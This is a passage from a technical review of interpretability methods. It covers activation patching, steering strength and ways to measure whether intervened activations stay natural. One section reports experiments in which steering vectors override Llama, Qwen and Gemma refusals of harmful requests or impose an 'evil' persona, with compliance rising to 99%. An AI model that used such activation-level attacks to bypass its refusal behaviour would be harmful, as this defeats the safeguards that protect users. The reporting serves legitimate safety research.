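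Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task with language models that had random weights. These models could not have learned to track repeated names, so the match must have come from the map. Sutter and colleagues also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

They found no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. However, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, which suggests a useful comparison. A researcher can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much simpler the map is for the trained one. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this extreme flexibility but not the problems with DAS described above, which can arise with only a single direction.

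### Training swaps to resemble natural states

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by changing what the search rewards. Their counterfactual latent loss pulls each swapped state towards natural states that have the intended values of the variables. Suppose that one variable is −1 or 1 and another runs from 0 to 4. If the base has the values (−1, 2) and the source has (1, 4), swapping the second variable should give (−1, 4). The researcher averages the activations from inputs that really have these values and uses the average, h*, as a target for the swapped state h′:

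loss = ½ ‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*).

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. A researcher can add this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual DAS loss.

They tested a modified version that applied the loss only within the learned subspaces and dropped the usual DAS loss. The test used synthetic activations with these two variables and 16 dimensions of noise, and a small network that classified the ten combinations of values.

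| Training | Distance between swapped and natural states | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far points in one set would have to move on average to match the other, fell by more than three-quarters while accuracy stayed almost the same. The second method never rewards a larger effect on the output, so it also removes the incentive that Tanyel and Ayvaz blame for inflated effects. However, Grant and colleagues did not measure inflation.

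The latent loss also improved accuracy when the training classes were closely spaced and the test classes were widely spaced, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, those with a larger distance tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so part of this relationship may be due to other differences between the combinations.

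Grant and colleagues also added the original loss to Boundless DAS, a variant that learns how many coordinates to swap, and tested it on a language model with 7 billion parameters. When the loss had a small weight, the swapped states moved closer to natural ones and accuracy stayed about the same. Their evidence that the loss improves accuracy on new classes comes only from the synthetic tests.

The 7-billion-parameter experiment also had an overlap problem, because the dataset contained few examples with exactly the values that a swap was supposed to produce. The researchers therefore generated a matching prompt for each swap. This works when the combination of values is only missing from the dataset, but if no prompt produces it, there is no natural state to use as a target. Even when matching states exist, their average may not be a natural state, as with mean ablation.

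Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. The pathways that Liu and Chen planted kept every neuron within its natural range, so a researcher may also need to penalise unusual activity in later layers. The loss also depends on the hypothesis being tested, because the proposed algorithm's variables determine which natural states count as matches. If the network doesn't use those variables, the search may still find swaps that look natural and give the predicted answers.

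## Choosing how strongly to steer

Researchers who steer a model choose how far to move its activations, and they can choose a distance far larger than the difference between any two natural activations. When they instead swap activations between two prompts, the prompts determine the distance.

### Building a steering vector

The most common method is a difference of means. A researcher collects texts that show some concept and texts that don't, averages the activations at one layer over each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

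v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Steering then adds αv to the activation h, usually at every token position. At a strength of α = 1, an activation at the centre of the second set moves to the centre of the first. At α = 5, it overshoots that centre by four times the distance between the two centres.

The other common source of steering vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. As *The Eiffel Tower Llama* explains, an encoder gives each feature a value, and a decoder holds one vector per feature. Researchers then work out what a feature represents, for example by reading the texts on which its value is highest. If a feature has value a and decoder vector d, multiplying the feature by c gives

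h′ = h + (c − 1)a d.

The multiplications by 15 that Grant and colleagues mention therefore add 14 times the feature's original contribution. The multiplier alone doesn't show whether the result is unnatural. If a feature is 0.5 on this prompt and reaches 10 on others, multiplying by 15 gives 7.5, which is within its range. If it starts at 4, the result is 60, which is far outside that range. Multiplying does nothing to a feature whose value is zero, so researchers who want to introduce an absent concept instead set the feature to a fixed value, which they call clamping.

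Some experiments replace the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Grant and colleagues found that these reconstructions differ measurably from natural activations. The formula above avoids this problem by adding only the change in the feature to the original activation.

### What happens as the strength rises

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which steering changes each token's logit in proportion to the steering strength α. In an invented example with three tokens, the logit of "the" stays at 5, the logit of "happy" is 2 + α, and the logit of "ecstatic" is −2 + 2α.

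| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 84.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" gains twice as quickly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall this way, while the probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. A researcher who measured only the concept would conclude that 8 is the best strength, although at that strength the model predicts "ecstatic" almost every time.

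Adding a steering vector v with strength α also raises cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For small α, the increase is proportional to α², so halving α roughly halves the effect on the logits but cuts the increase in cross-entropy to a quarter. At very large α, cross-entropy levels off because LayerNorm rescales the residual stream and αv outweighs everything else in it. The output then becomes the same for every prompt, so the experiment can no longer be used to study how the network processes a particular prompt.

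Experiments on 11 language models mostly matched these predictions. The main exception was that punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token at certain strengths, which interrupted the S-shaped curve.

### Plateaus under small changes

Real networks also respond less smoothly to small doses than the simplified model does. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token and gradually moved that token's early activation from one prompt's value to the other's. For some pairs, GPT-2 Large's output changed steadily. For others, it hardly changed at first, switched abruptly, and then hardly changed again. Holding the MLPs' outputs fixed removed the flat stretches, but holding attention fixed did not. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that networks with random weights don't have such regions, so training seems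 to produce them.

A small dose may have no effect because the activation stays on a plateau, even if the network uses the direction. A slightly larger dose may cross a boundary and have a large effect, so testing only one small dose can't distinguish a plateau from a direction the network doesn't use.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether plateaus depend on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and measured how far they had to rotate them before later layers responded strongly. In Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means directions for wealth and gender had more effect than random directions at every angle.

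They then compared pure directions with mixtures of two. If a network responds only to the overall size of a change, an even mixture needs to be no larger than either pure direction, once each is measured against its own threshold. The median result implies that the mixture must be about 5% larger for difference-of-means directions, and less than 1% larger for differences between randomly paired activations. They found the same pattern for difference-of-means directions in five other models.

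The 5% difference is small but consistent with networks suppressing random disturbances more than meaningful ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider another explanation, that later layers move slightly unnatural states back towards natural ones. If so, many small departures from natural support would be harmless to the final output, though a researcher would still have to check this for their particular edit.

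### A proof that no prompt produces a steered state

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces the same activation as steering. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to activations misses some points.

Each prompt is a finite string of tokens, so the set of possible prompts is countable. Activation space is continuous, so prompts can reach almost none of its points. If a researcher adds a random vector to a natural activation, the probability of landing exactly on a point that some prompt reaches is zero.

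Real steering vectors aren't random, however, because researchers compute them from the network itself. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the network's initial weights Θ as random and define, for any two different prompts,

g(Θ) = ‖steered activation on one prompt − natural activation on the other‖².

The function g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero, much as w² − 3w is zero at just two values of w. One set of weights for which g is not zero is enough to rule out the first case, and the proof constructs one for every kind of prompt pair. There are countably many pairs, so their zero probabilities still add up to zero. For trained networks, the proof relies on an earlier result that a finite number of training steps preserves this kind of property.

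They also consider a vector chosen deliberately to match another prompt's activation at one token. The match almost surely breaks at the next token.

The proof has several assumptions:

- **Smooth activation functions.** The network must use functions such as GELU or tanh. ReLU, which has a sharp corner, doesn't qualify.
- **Varied contrast sets.** Each set needs at least two prompts, lengths must vary, and the prompts in a set can't all have the same token at any position. Chat models usually put the same formatting tokens at the start of every prompt, which breaks the last condition. The theorem probably still holds, but it would need a different construction.
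- **Exact arithmetic.** Computers round numbers, so only finitely many activations are possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 2,000 tokens than there are vectors of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each. This doesn't show that a prompt matches any given steered state, but counting alone can no longer rule it out.

### Tests on three models

Mishra and colleagues tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with two kinds of steering, one that stops the model from refusing harmful requests and one that gives it an "evil" persona. They used ten prompts for each.

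The first test used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one position at a time, trying every token and keeping the one that matches. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token every time on steered activations. When forced to choose the nearest token anyway, it usually returned the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

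The failure at the first token is weak evidence that steered states are unusual. The network has read only that token, so there is just one possible natural state for each token in the vocabulary. Adding any steering vector that isn't tiny will produce a state that matches none of them.

In the second test, the prompt contained up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before the final request. With 32 or more, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered activations than with no examples. This suggests that the examples and the steering vector change behaviour in different ways. However, a long prefix also changes activations for reasons unrelated to refusal, which may account for part of the distance.

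### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to almost any continuous edit, however small. If a researcher adds a billionth of a steering vector, no prompt will match the resulting activation exactly, yet the output will be practically unchanged. The lack of an exact match therefore doesn't show that a steered state produces unusual behaviour.

To show that a steered state is unusual, a researcher needs to compare its approximate distance from natural states with the distances between natural states. The researcher also needs evidence that the network processes the steered state differently. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

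Steering a model and forcing the first word of its answer can produce similar behaviour. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with about 4% of harmful requests normally, 99% under steering, and 93% when its answer had to begin with "Here". A version trained to resist changes to its activations complied with none of the requests in the normal and "Here" conditions, but with 91% under steering. Successful steering therefore doesn't show whether text alone could produce the same behaviour.

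### Moving steered states back

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, try to make steered states more natural by modeling what natural ones look like. They trained a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it read web text. They mixed each activation with random noise and trained the diffusion model to recover the original.

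One method corrects a steered activation by mixing it half and half with noise, then using a diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs unusual details, and the diffusion model replaces them with typical ones.

In tests with autoencoder features, personas and positive sentiment, this correction made the steered concept stronger in the text at the same level of fluency. In one example, Llama 8B continued a sentence about government plans. With steering alone, it wrote about building "a new 1,000,000,000" followed by more zeros. With stronger steering plus the correction, it described a new 1,000 km railway line. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

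Luo and colleagues changed the state and saw fluency recover, which is better evidence that unnatural states reduce fluency than a curve fit would be. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models quality as declining with distance from natural states and fits observed curves well, but other explanations could produce similar curves.

The method treats each token separately, so a corrected state may be typical of some text but not of this prompt. It also loses information, because the diffusion model receives only a noised version of the original activation. Even when Luo and colleagues applied the method to unsteered activations, Llama 8B's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an autoencoder's reconstructions.

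### Does the correction remove the effect?

A simple case shows what the correction keeps. Suppose that natural activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ along some direction, on a scale where the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. With a half-and-half mixture, an ideal diffusion model keeps this fraction of a steering shift on average:

σ / √(σ² + 1).

| Natural standard deviation along the direction | Share of the shift that remains |
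|---|---|
| 0 (dormant) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 95% |

The correction removes changes along dormant directions, such as the one behind the illusory subspace in the three-unit network. But it also removes most of a shift along a direction that varies little because its concept is rare in web text. It doesn't guarantee a natural result either, since a shift of 10 standard deviations in the third row would still be about 7 after the correction. A real diffusion model is more flexible than this, so the percentages are only a guide.

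A researcher can test what happened by also correcting the unsteered activation. With P for the correction, using the same noise both times, the remaining effect is

f(P(h + αv)) − f(P(h)).

The researcher should also measure how much of the shift along v remains after the correction. If most of it remains but the effect disappears, the effect probably depended on the unnatural part of the state. If most of the shift is gone, the correction has undone the intervention, so the test provides little evidence about the effect.

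Another approach is to stay within the natural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days lie on a curve, a straight line between two days can pass through states that correspond to no day. Steering along the fitted curve changed the answer more smoothly and in a more orderly way than steering along a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage when steering a model's estimate of a numerical distribution. Both methods need enough natural examples to fit the curve, which may be difficult for a concept such as honesty.

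### Reporting a dose-response curve

Recent studies show why testing a steering vector at one strength with one score is not enough. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength of a difference-of-means vector from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered a combined score for fluency and instruction following from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04, but the concept score was still rising because the judge detected concept-related words in incoherent text.

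*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives steering strength as a multiple of the average activation's length, which makes layers easier to compare, and reports a confidence interval at each strength. The share of replies that respected the user's intent rose from 0.65 without steering to 0.82 at half that length and 0.98 at the full length. The study excludes a strength of 1.5 because it made replies incoherent. Plotting such strengths and marking them is more informative. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) does this by leaving points with low fluency unconnected to the rest of the curve.

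Few studies also track the activations themselves. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports how far the activations move at each steering strength, along with cross-entropy and response length.

A full report also needs control vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Vectors drawn uniformly from all directions are a weak control, because natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many of the low-variance directions may have little effect on later layers. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes using the difference between two real activations instead. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average 30 such differences between random pairs, so the control is built like a difference-of-means vector but has no shared concept.

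Before steering, the Colosseum prompt has a logit difference of 4 in favour of "Rome". A report on steering with the "France" vector might look like this (all numbers are invented).

| Strength (share of average activation length) | Fall in logit difference | Fall that 95% of control vectors stay below | Rise in cross-entropy | Distance from natural states (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
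| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 6.9 |

At a strength of 0.1, the vector has no more effect than the controls, possibly because the activation is still on a plateau. The row for 0.25 is the best evidence about the network's natural mechanism, even though the answer is still "Rome". The effect is well above the controls, and the steered state is almost as close to natural states as an unsteered one is. Someone who wants to control the answer would choose 0.5, the lowest strength in the table that changes it to "Paris". Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for control, in which one excludes strengths at which the output degenerates and then maximises the concept within a fixed limit on lost quality. The effect is largest at 2, but control vectors can have nearly as much effect at that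 strength, so it is poor evidence that the network represents France along this direction.

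## Measuring how far an intervened state lies from natural ones

The steering table in the last section gave each state's distance from natural states, on a scale where an unsteered state scores 1. Researchers can compute such a distance in many ways, some of which give almost every natural state an unnatural score, while others give normal scores to states that are far from natural. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how natural states score.

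### Calibrating on held-out states

A researcher can find out by scoring some natural states as if they were intervened ones:

1. Choose reference inputs from the distribution that the claim names, such as sentences of the form "The [landmark] is in".
2. Choose the sites at which to compare activations.
3. Set aside some of the inputs, keeping all the states from any one prompt on the same side of the split.
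4. Compute the distance from the remaining reference states to each held-out state and to each intervened state.
5. Find the distance that 95% of held-out states stay below, and count the intervened states beyond it. If they resemble natural states, about 5% will be.

With 100 held-out states, the cut-off in the last step depends on the five most distant ones, so it is better to have thousands.

The choice of reference inputs matters as much as the choice of target population does in epidemiology. Grant and colleagues call a state divergent if it lies outside the natural states of the class the intervention aims to produce. If a patch is meant to make the network represent a French landmark, the right comparison is with natural states for French landmarks. A state might be typical of activations across all web text and still never occur when the prompt names a French landmark.

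A patched component's output looks natural on its own. Any mismatch appears where that output joins the rest of the residual stream, so researchers should measure the distance from natural states there and at a few later layers.

None of these steps uses the network's output, so a researcher can fix the cut-off before seeing any effects. King and Zeng likewise designed their tests for regression to depend on the explanatory variables but not on the outcome or the choice of model.

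### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | The state's length divided by the average natural length | Changes of direction |
| Cosine similarity | How closely the state's direction matches that of a natural state | Changes of scale |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The distance to the closest reference state | Small moves in directions where natural states hardly vary |
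| Mahalanobis distance | The distance from the average, in standard deviations along each direction | Gaps between clusters, and a large move along one direction among many |
| Local-PCA residual | The distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby reference states | Moves along the surface, however long |
| Convex-hull membership | Whether the state is a weighted average of reference states | Gaps inside the hull |
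| Earth mover's distance | How far one set of states must move, on average, to match another | Which states are unusual, and whether each one suits its prompt |
| Classifier | The probability that a state is intervened and not natural | Whether the difference affects the network |

Cosine similarity to the original stays at 1 even when a whole activation is multiplied by 15, so it is worth reporting alongside the norm ratio, which detects rescaling but not rotation. Both measures take little compute, but they can't detect an edit that keeps the activation's length and moves it slightly into a dormant direction.

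The local-PCA residual is better at that. PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For each reference state, Grant and colleagues take its nearest neighbours, keep the directions that explain 95% of their variation, and measure how far the tested state lies from the resulting surface. But 20 neighbours can define a surface of at most 19 dimensions, so if natural states vary in hundreds of directions, held-out natural states will have large residuals too.

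Earth mover's distance compares whole sets of states, so it can miss a mismatch between a state and its prompt. In resample ablation, for example, the inserted outputs have the same distribution as the component's natural outputs. The distance between the two sets is then no larger than between two natural samples, even if every inserted output conflicts with the prompt it is inserted into. Earth mover's distance also averages over states, so if 1% of them move by 50 units and the rest don't move, the distance is at most 0.5.

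A very small distance can also be a warning. For the component that outputs either 4 or 10, mean ablation inserts a 7. This value has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and lies inside the convex hull, but no prompt produces it.

This gets worse with more dimensions. Suppose natural states have 768 independent coordinates, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two natural states are then typically about 39 units apart, and even the closest of 10,000 reference states is about 36 units from a new natural state. The average state is only about 28 units from a typical natural one. Mean ablation substitutes this average, so its result looks more natural than any real state when measured by nearest-neighbour distance. To catch this, one can count the intervened states that lie closer to the reference states than almost all held-out natural states do.

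### Mahalanobis distance in many dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance of an activation h′ is

D = √((h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)),

where μ is the average of the reference states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the average, and a cut-off of 2 flags about 5% of a bell curve.

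In d dimensions, D² is the sum of d terms, each a squared deviation that averages 1, so a typical natural state has a D of about √d. For 768 dimensions, √d is 27.7, and 95% of natural states have a D between about 26.3 and 29.1.

| Dimensions | Typical distance of a natural state | Natural states that a cut-off of 2 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 4 | 2 | 41% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
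| 768 | 27.7 | Practically all |
| 4,096 | 64 | Practically all |

The last column assumes that the states are normally distributed. The typical distance depends less on that assumption, because the average of D² over the states used to compute μ and Σ is almost exactly d for any distribution, provided there are enough states.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of its functions computes the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation and by default flags any distance above 2 "in σ units". The documented formula is the one above, with no division by √d or other correction for dimension. One of the models Nadaf tested has activations of 4,096 numbers, so natural states should typically score about 64. If the code follows the formula, it will flag nearly every activation. An undocumented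 adjustment could lower the distances, but users would still need held-out states to learn what a score of 2 means.

The library then labels a flagged patch "harmless" if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in reward between the two answers, and "pernicious" otherwise. If it flags every patch, these labels depend only on the size of the effect, so a component that matters on ordinary inputs would count as pernicious. Even with a correct cut-off, a value copied from another answer would usually go unflagged if it conflicted with the rest of the network, because Nadaf compares each patched activation with the natural outputs of the same component.

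Dividing D by √d gives natural states a typical score of 1, but it doesn't prevent dilution. If an edit moves a state by five standard deviations along a single direction, D² rises by about 25, and D goes from 27.7 to 28.2. That is well within the natural range, although fewer than one in a million natural states would be that extreme along that direction. A researcher who knows the edit's direction should therefore also report how many standard deviations the edit moves the state along it.

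Estimating the covariance matrix Σ introduces another error. When a researcher estimates Σ from 2,000 reference states in 768 dimensions, those states have a typical distance of 27.7 from their own mean, but new states from the same normal distribution have a typical distance of about 35.3. Without held-out states as a baseline, the researcher would conclude that a typical unmodified new activation was more than a quarter too far away. With fewer reference states than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse.

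One remedy is to compute D only within the directions in which the reference states vary most, and to report the distance outside them separately. The separate distance is essential because a dormant direction would be among those left out of D.

### King and Zeng's convex-hull test

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. King and Zeng treat a counterfactual inside the hull of the data as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation. Constructing the hull is impractical with more than a few variables, but a linear program can check whether a given point is inside it by testing whether suitable weights exist.

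For treatment effects, *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes the test as requiring every treated person to lie in the hull of the untreated people, and vice versa. It adds that this is difficult to achieve with even a moderate number of covariates.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show how severe the difficulty becomes. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the existing points unless their number exceeds roughly

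2^(d/2) / d.

For 768 dimensions, this is about 5 × 10¹¹², so no sample of activations could be large enough.

Real activations don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested the internal representations of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 coordinates at random and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Coordinates used | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR (small photographs) | ImageNet (larger photographs) |
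|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

The ImageNet hull was built from a million training images, yet 99% of ordinary test images fell outside it even when only 30 coordinates were used. Falling outside such a hull, like exceeding a Mahalanobis cut-off of 2, is therefore almost no evidence that a state is unnatural.

Activations often lie near a surface of few dimensions, but this may not avoid the problem. Balestriero and colleagues show that the problem depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. For example, a one-dimensional curve that winds through hundreds of directions has a convex hull with hundreds of dimensions.

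Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the test should use the coordinates of the curved surface itself. Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder to compress the last hidden layer of several image classifiers from 128 numbers to a few. Four or eight were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images fell inside the hull of the training images. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, which is a good reason to prefer a graded distance to a yes-or-no test.

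However, compression can hide what is unnatural about an intervened state. In the three-unit network from the section on subspaces, every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), so one number describes it completely. An encoder that uses only the first unit would give the illusory state (3, 2, 1) the code 3, the same code as the natural state (3, 0, 3). The code would not show that the second unit is active. Decoding it gives (3, 0, 3), which is about 2.8 away from the actual state, so the researcher needs to check this reconstruction error as well as the code.

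King and Zeng also offer a graded measure, based on Gower's distance. It takes the absolute difference between two cases on each variable, divides it by that variable's range in the data, and averages the results over all variables. The researcher then finds what fraction of the data lies near the counterfactual. This works for a handful of political variables, but in a layer of 768 neurons, moving one neuron across its full range adds only 1/768 to the distance.

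### A classifier as a propensity score

In epidemiology, the propensity score is the probability that a person with given covariates receives the treatment. It reduces many covariates to one number, which makes poor overlap between treated and untreated people easier to see. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart, 2021) estimates the score by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. It sorts the scores into 100 bins and looks for gaps, which are bins that contain only one group. It then tests whether each gap could be due to chance and fits a decision tree that describes the people in the gaps.

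Wolf and colleagues tried this on a company's marketing emails. They deleted from the emailed group all customers whose profiles were 1,500 to 1,800 days old and who had received their last email less than 50 days before. The method recovered the rule they had used to choose which customers to delete.

The same procedure can work on activations, with "intervened" in place of "treated". If there are equal numbers of natural and intervened states and the scores are well calibrated, states with a score of 0.99 are 99 times as common among the intervened states as among the natural ones. The decision tree could show which prompts or features produce the gaps, and so where the intervention needs to change.

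Only high scores are a problem for a natural-mechanism claim. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that estimating the effect on treated people requires untreated people who resemble them. It doesn't require every untreated person to resemble a treated one. Similarly, intervened states need natural states near them, but the intervention doesn't have to produce states near every natural one.

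D'Amour and colleagues study a condition called strict overlap, under which every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η. If η is 0.1, no classifier can tell the groups apart with more than 90% accuracy. They also limit how much the groups can differ on average. If the groups are equally large and the p covariates are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the group means is at most

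2.67 / √p.

This allows a gap of 0.84 standard deviations with 10 covariates, but only 0.10 with 768. Correlated covariates loosen the limit, and activations are often strongly correlated, so the 0.10 figure does not apply directly as a cut-off. Still, the calculation shows why a classifier can become very accurate by combining many differences that would look trivial one neuron at a time.

Adjusting for more covariates makes it more plausible that epidemiologists have measured every source of confounding, but it also makes treatment easier to predict and overlap harder to achieve. A similar trade-off arises when a researcher records more of a network's state. Including several layers and token positions makes it easier to detect a mismatch between a patched component and its surroundings. But earlier activations exactly determine later ones in the unmodified network, so almost any edit is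 detectable if the researcher records enough of the state.

High accuracy from a classifier trained to tell edited states from natural ones doesn't show that an edit is harmful. If a coordinate is always exactly 0 on natural inputs and an edit sets it to 0.001, a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly even if the edit had no effect on later layers. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the groups overlap, because a better classifier or a larger sample might find a difference. Researchers can check the classifier's sensitivity by testing it on edits of known size, such as zero ablation.

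### How often do standard interventions leave the natural set?

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural states can produce an unnatural one unless every combination of individually natural values is itself natural. The disc example in the section on prompt pairs, where a patch lands at √2 times the radius, is a special case of this theorem.

The proof builds any such combination one coordinate at a time. For each neuron, we choose a value that occurs in some natural state. We start with a natural state that has the chosen value for the first neuron, patch in the second neuron's value from a natural state that has it, then the third, and so on. If patching never leaves the natural set, the final state is natural too, and since we could have chosen any values, every such combination is natural. A convex natural set must therefore be a box with sides parallel to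 the axes. If gaps are allowed, the set could also be the four corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes.

Few networks are likely to meet this condition, since neurons in the same layer usually depend on one another. But we can't tell from the theorem how often patches leave the natural set or how far they go. If we draw pairs of points uniformly from the disc and swap one coordinate, about 9.5% of the results fall outside the disc, and none is more than 0.41 radii beyond the edge.

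Grant and colleagues therefore measured three methods in language models:

| Method | States measured | Natural states for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching, which adds a difference-of-means vector | 100 contexts at 4 token positions, in every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | States in which the intended content occurs naturally |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model | The original activations |
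| Boundless DAS | 1,000 swapped states from a 7-billion-parameter model | States with the values that the swap should produce |

For all three interventions, the earth mover's distance between intervened and natural states was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. Some of these interventions also produced the predicted behaviour with high accuracy, so good behavioural results don't rule out unnatural states. The researchers changed no feature in the autoencoder reconstruction, so an experiment that also multiplies a feature starts from a state that is already slightly unnatural.

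These comparisons show that typical interventions shift the distribution, but not what share of individual states fall outside the natural range. The 95% cut-off would measure that share. Plotting the states in two dimensions is a poor substitute, because Grant and colleagues found that how separate the groups looked didn't always match the measured distance.

They also stress that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid. King and Zeng met a related objection when critics proposed measures that rely on further assumptions about the data. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng accept that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are true, but argue that researchers are usually unsure of them. Interpretability researchers are better placed because they can test the later layers. If those layers respond to the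 intervened state as they do to natural ones, a large distance may be harmless. Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that a small distance doesn't guarantee that an intervention is harmless.

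## Testing whether an effect ran through a hidden pathway

A researcher can't tell from distance alone whether a departure matters, so they have to examine how later layers responded to it. The unusual part may not have affected those layers, or the layers may have produced the answer with units that never fire on ordinary text.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural support harmless if it doesn't undermine the claim an experiment is testing, and pernicious if it does. They worry mainly about hidden pathways, which they define as units, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural states in a given context but become active and influence behaviour under an intervention.

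Their clearest case of harmless divergence generalises the earlier matrix example, in which Wv = 0. Let ψ be the rest of the network and X a set of natural states. The behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

It contains every change that leaves the output the same when added to any state in X. So if an intervened state equals a natural state in X plus one of these changes, the network gives the same output for both.

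As in the matrix example, whether such a change is harmless depends on the claim. It could still undermine a claim about the layers in between. A researcher might also add the change on purpose, to check that the network ignores that direction.

Divergence can also be harmless when later layers ignore an activation's exact value. Suppose two activations, a and b, are both 1 on some prompts and both 4 on others, and later layers respond only to whether b is positive. Copying b from the first kind of prompt into the second gives a = 4 and b = 1, which no prompt produces, yet the output stays the same. This doesn't undermine the claim that later layers use the sign of b, but it would matter for a claim about how the network keeps a and b equal, because the swap breaks that relation.

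### How much later layers absorb

Trained language models rarely ignore a change completely, but later layers may shrink it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew synthetic activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, inserted them at a middle layer, and tracked how later layers changed their length.

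Natural activations usually grew a little from layer to layer, while the synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer in each of three models, this difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two groups were constructed to have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance, so the difference found in the layers' response would be largely undetectable from that distance.

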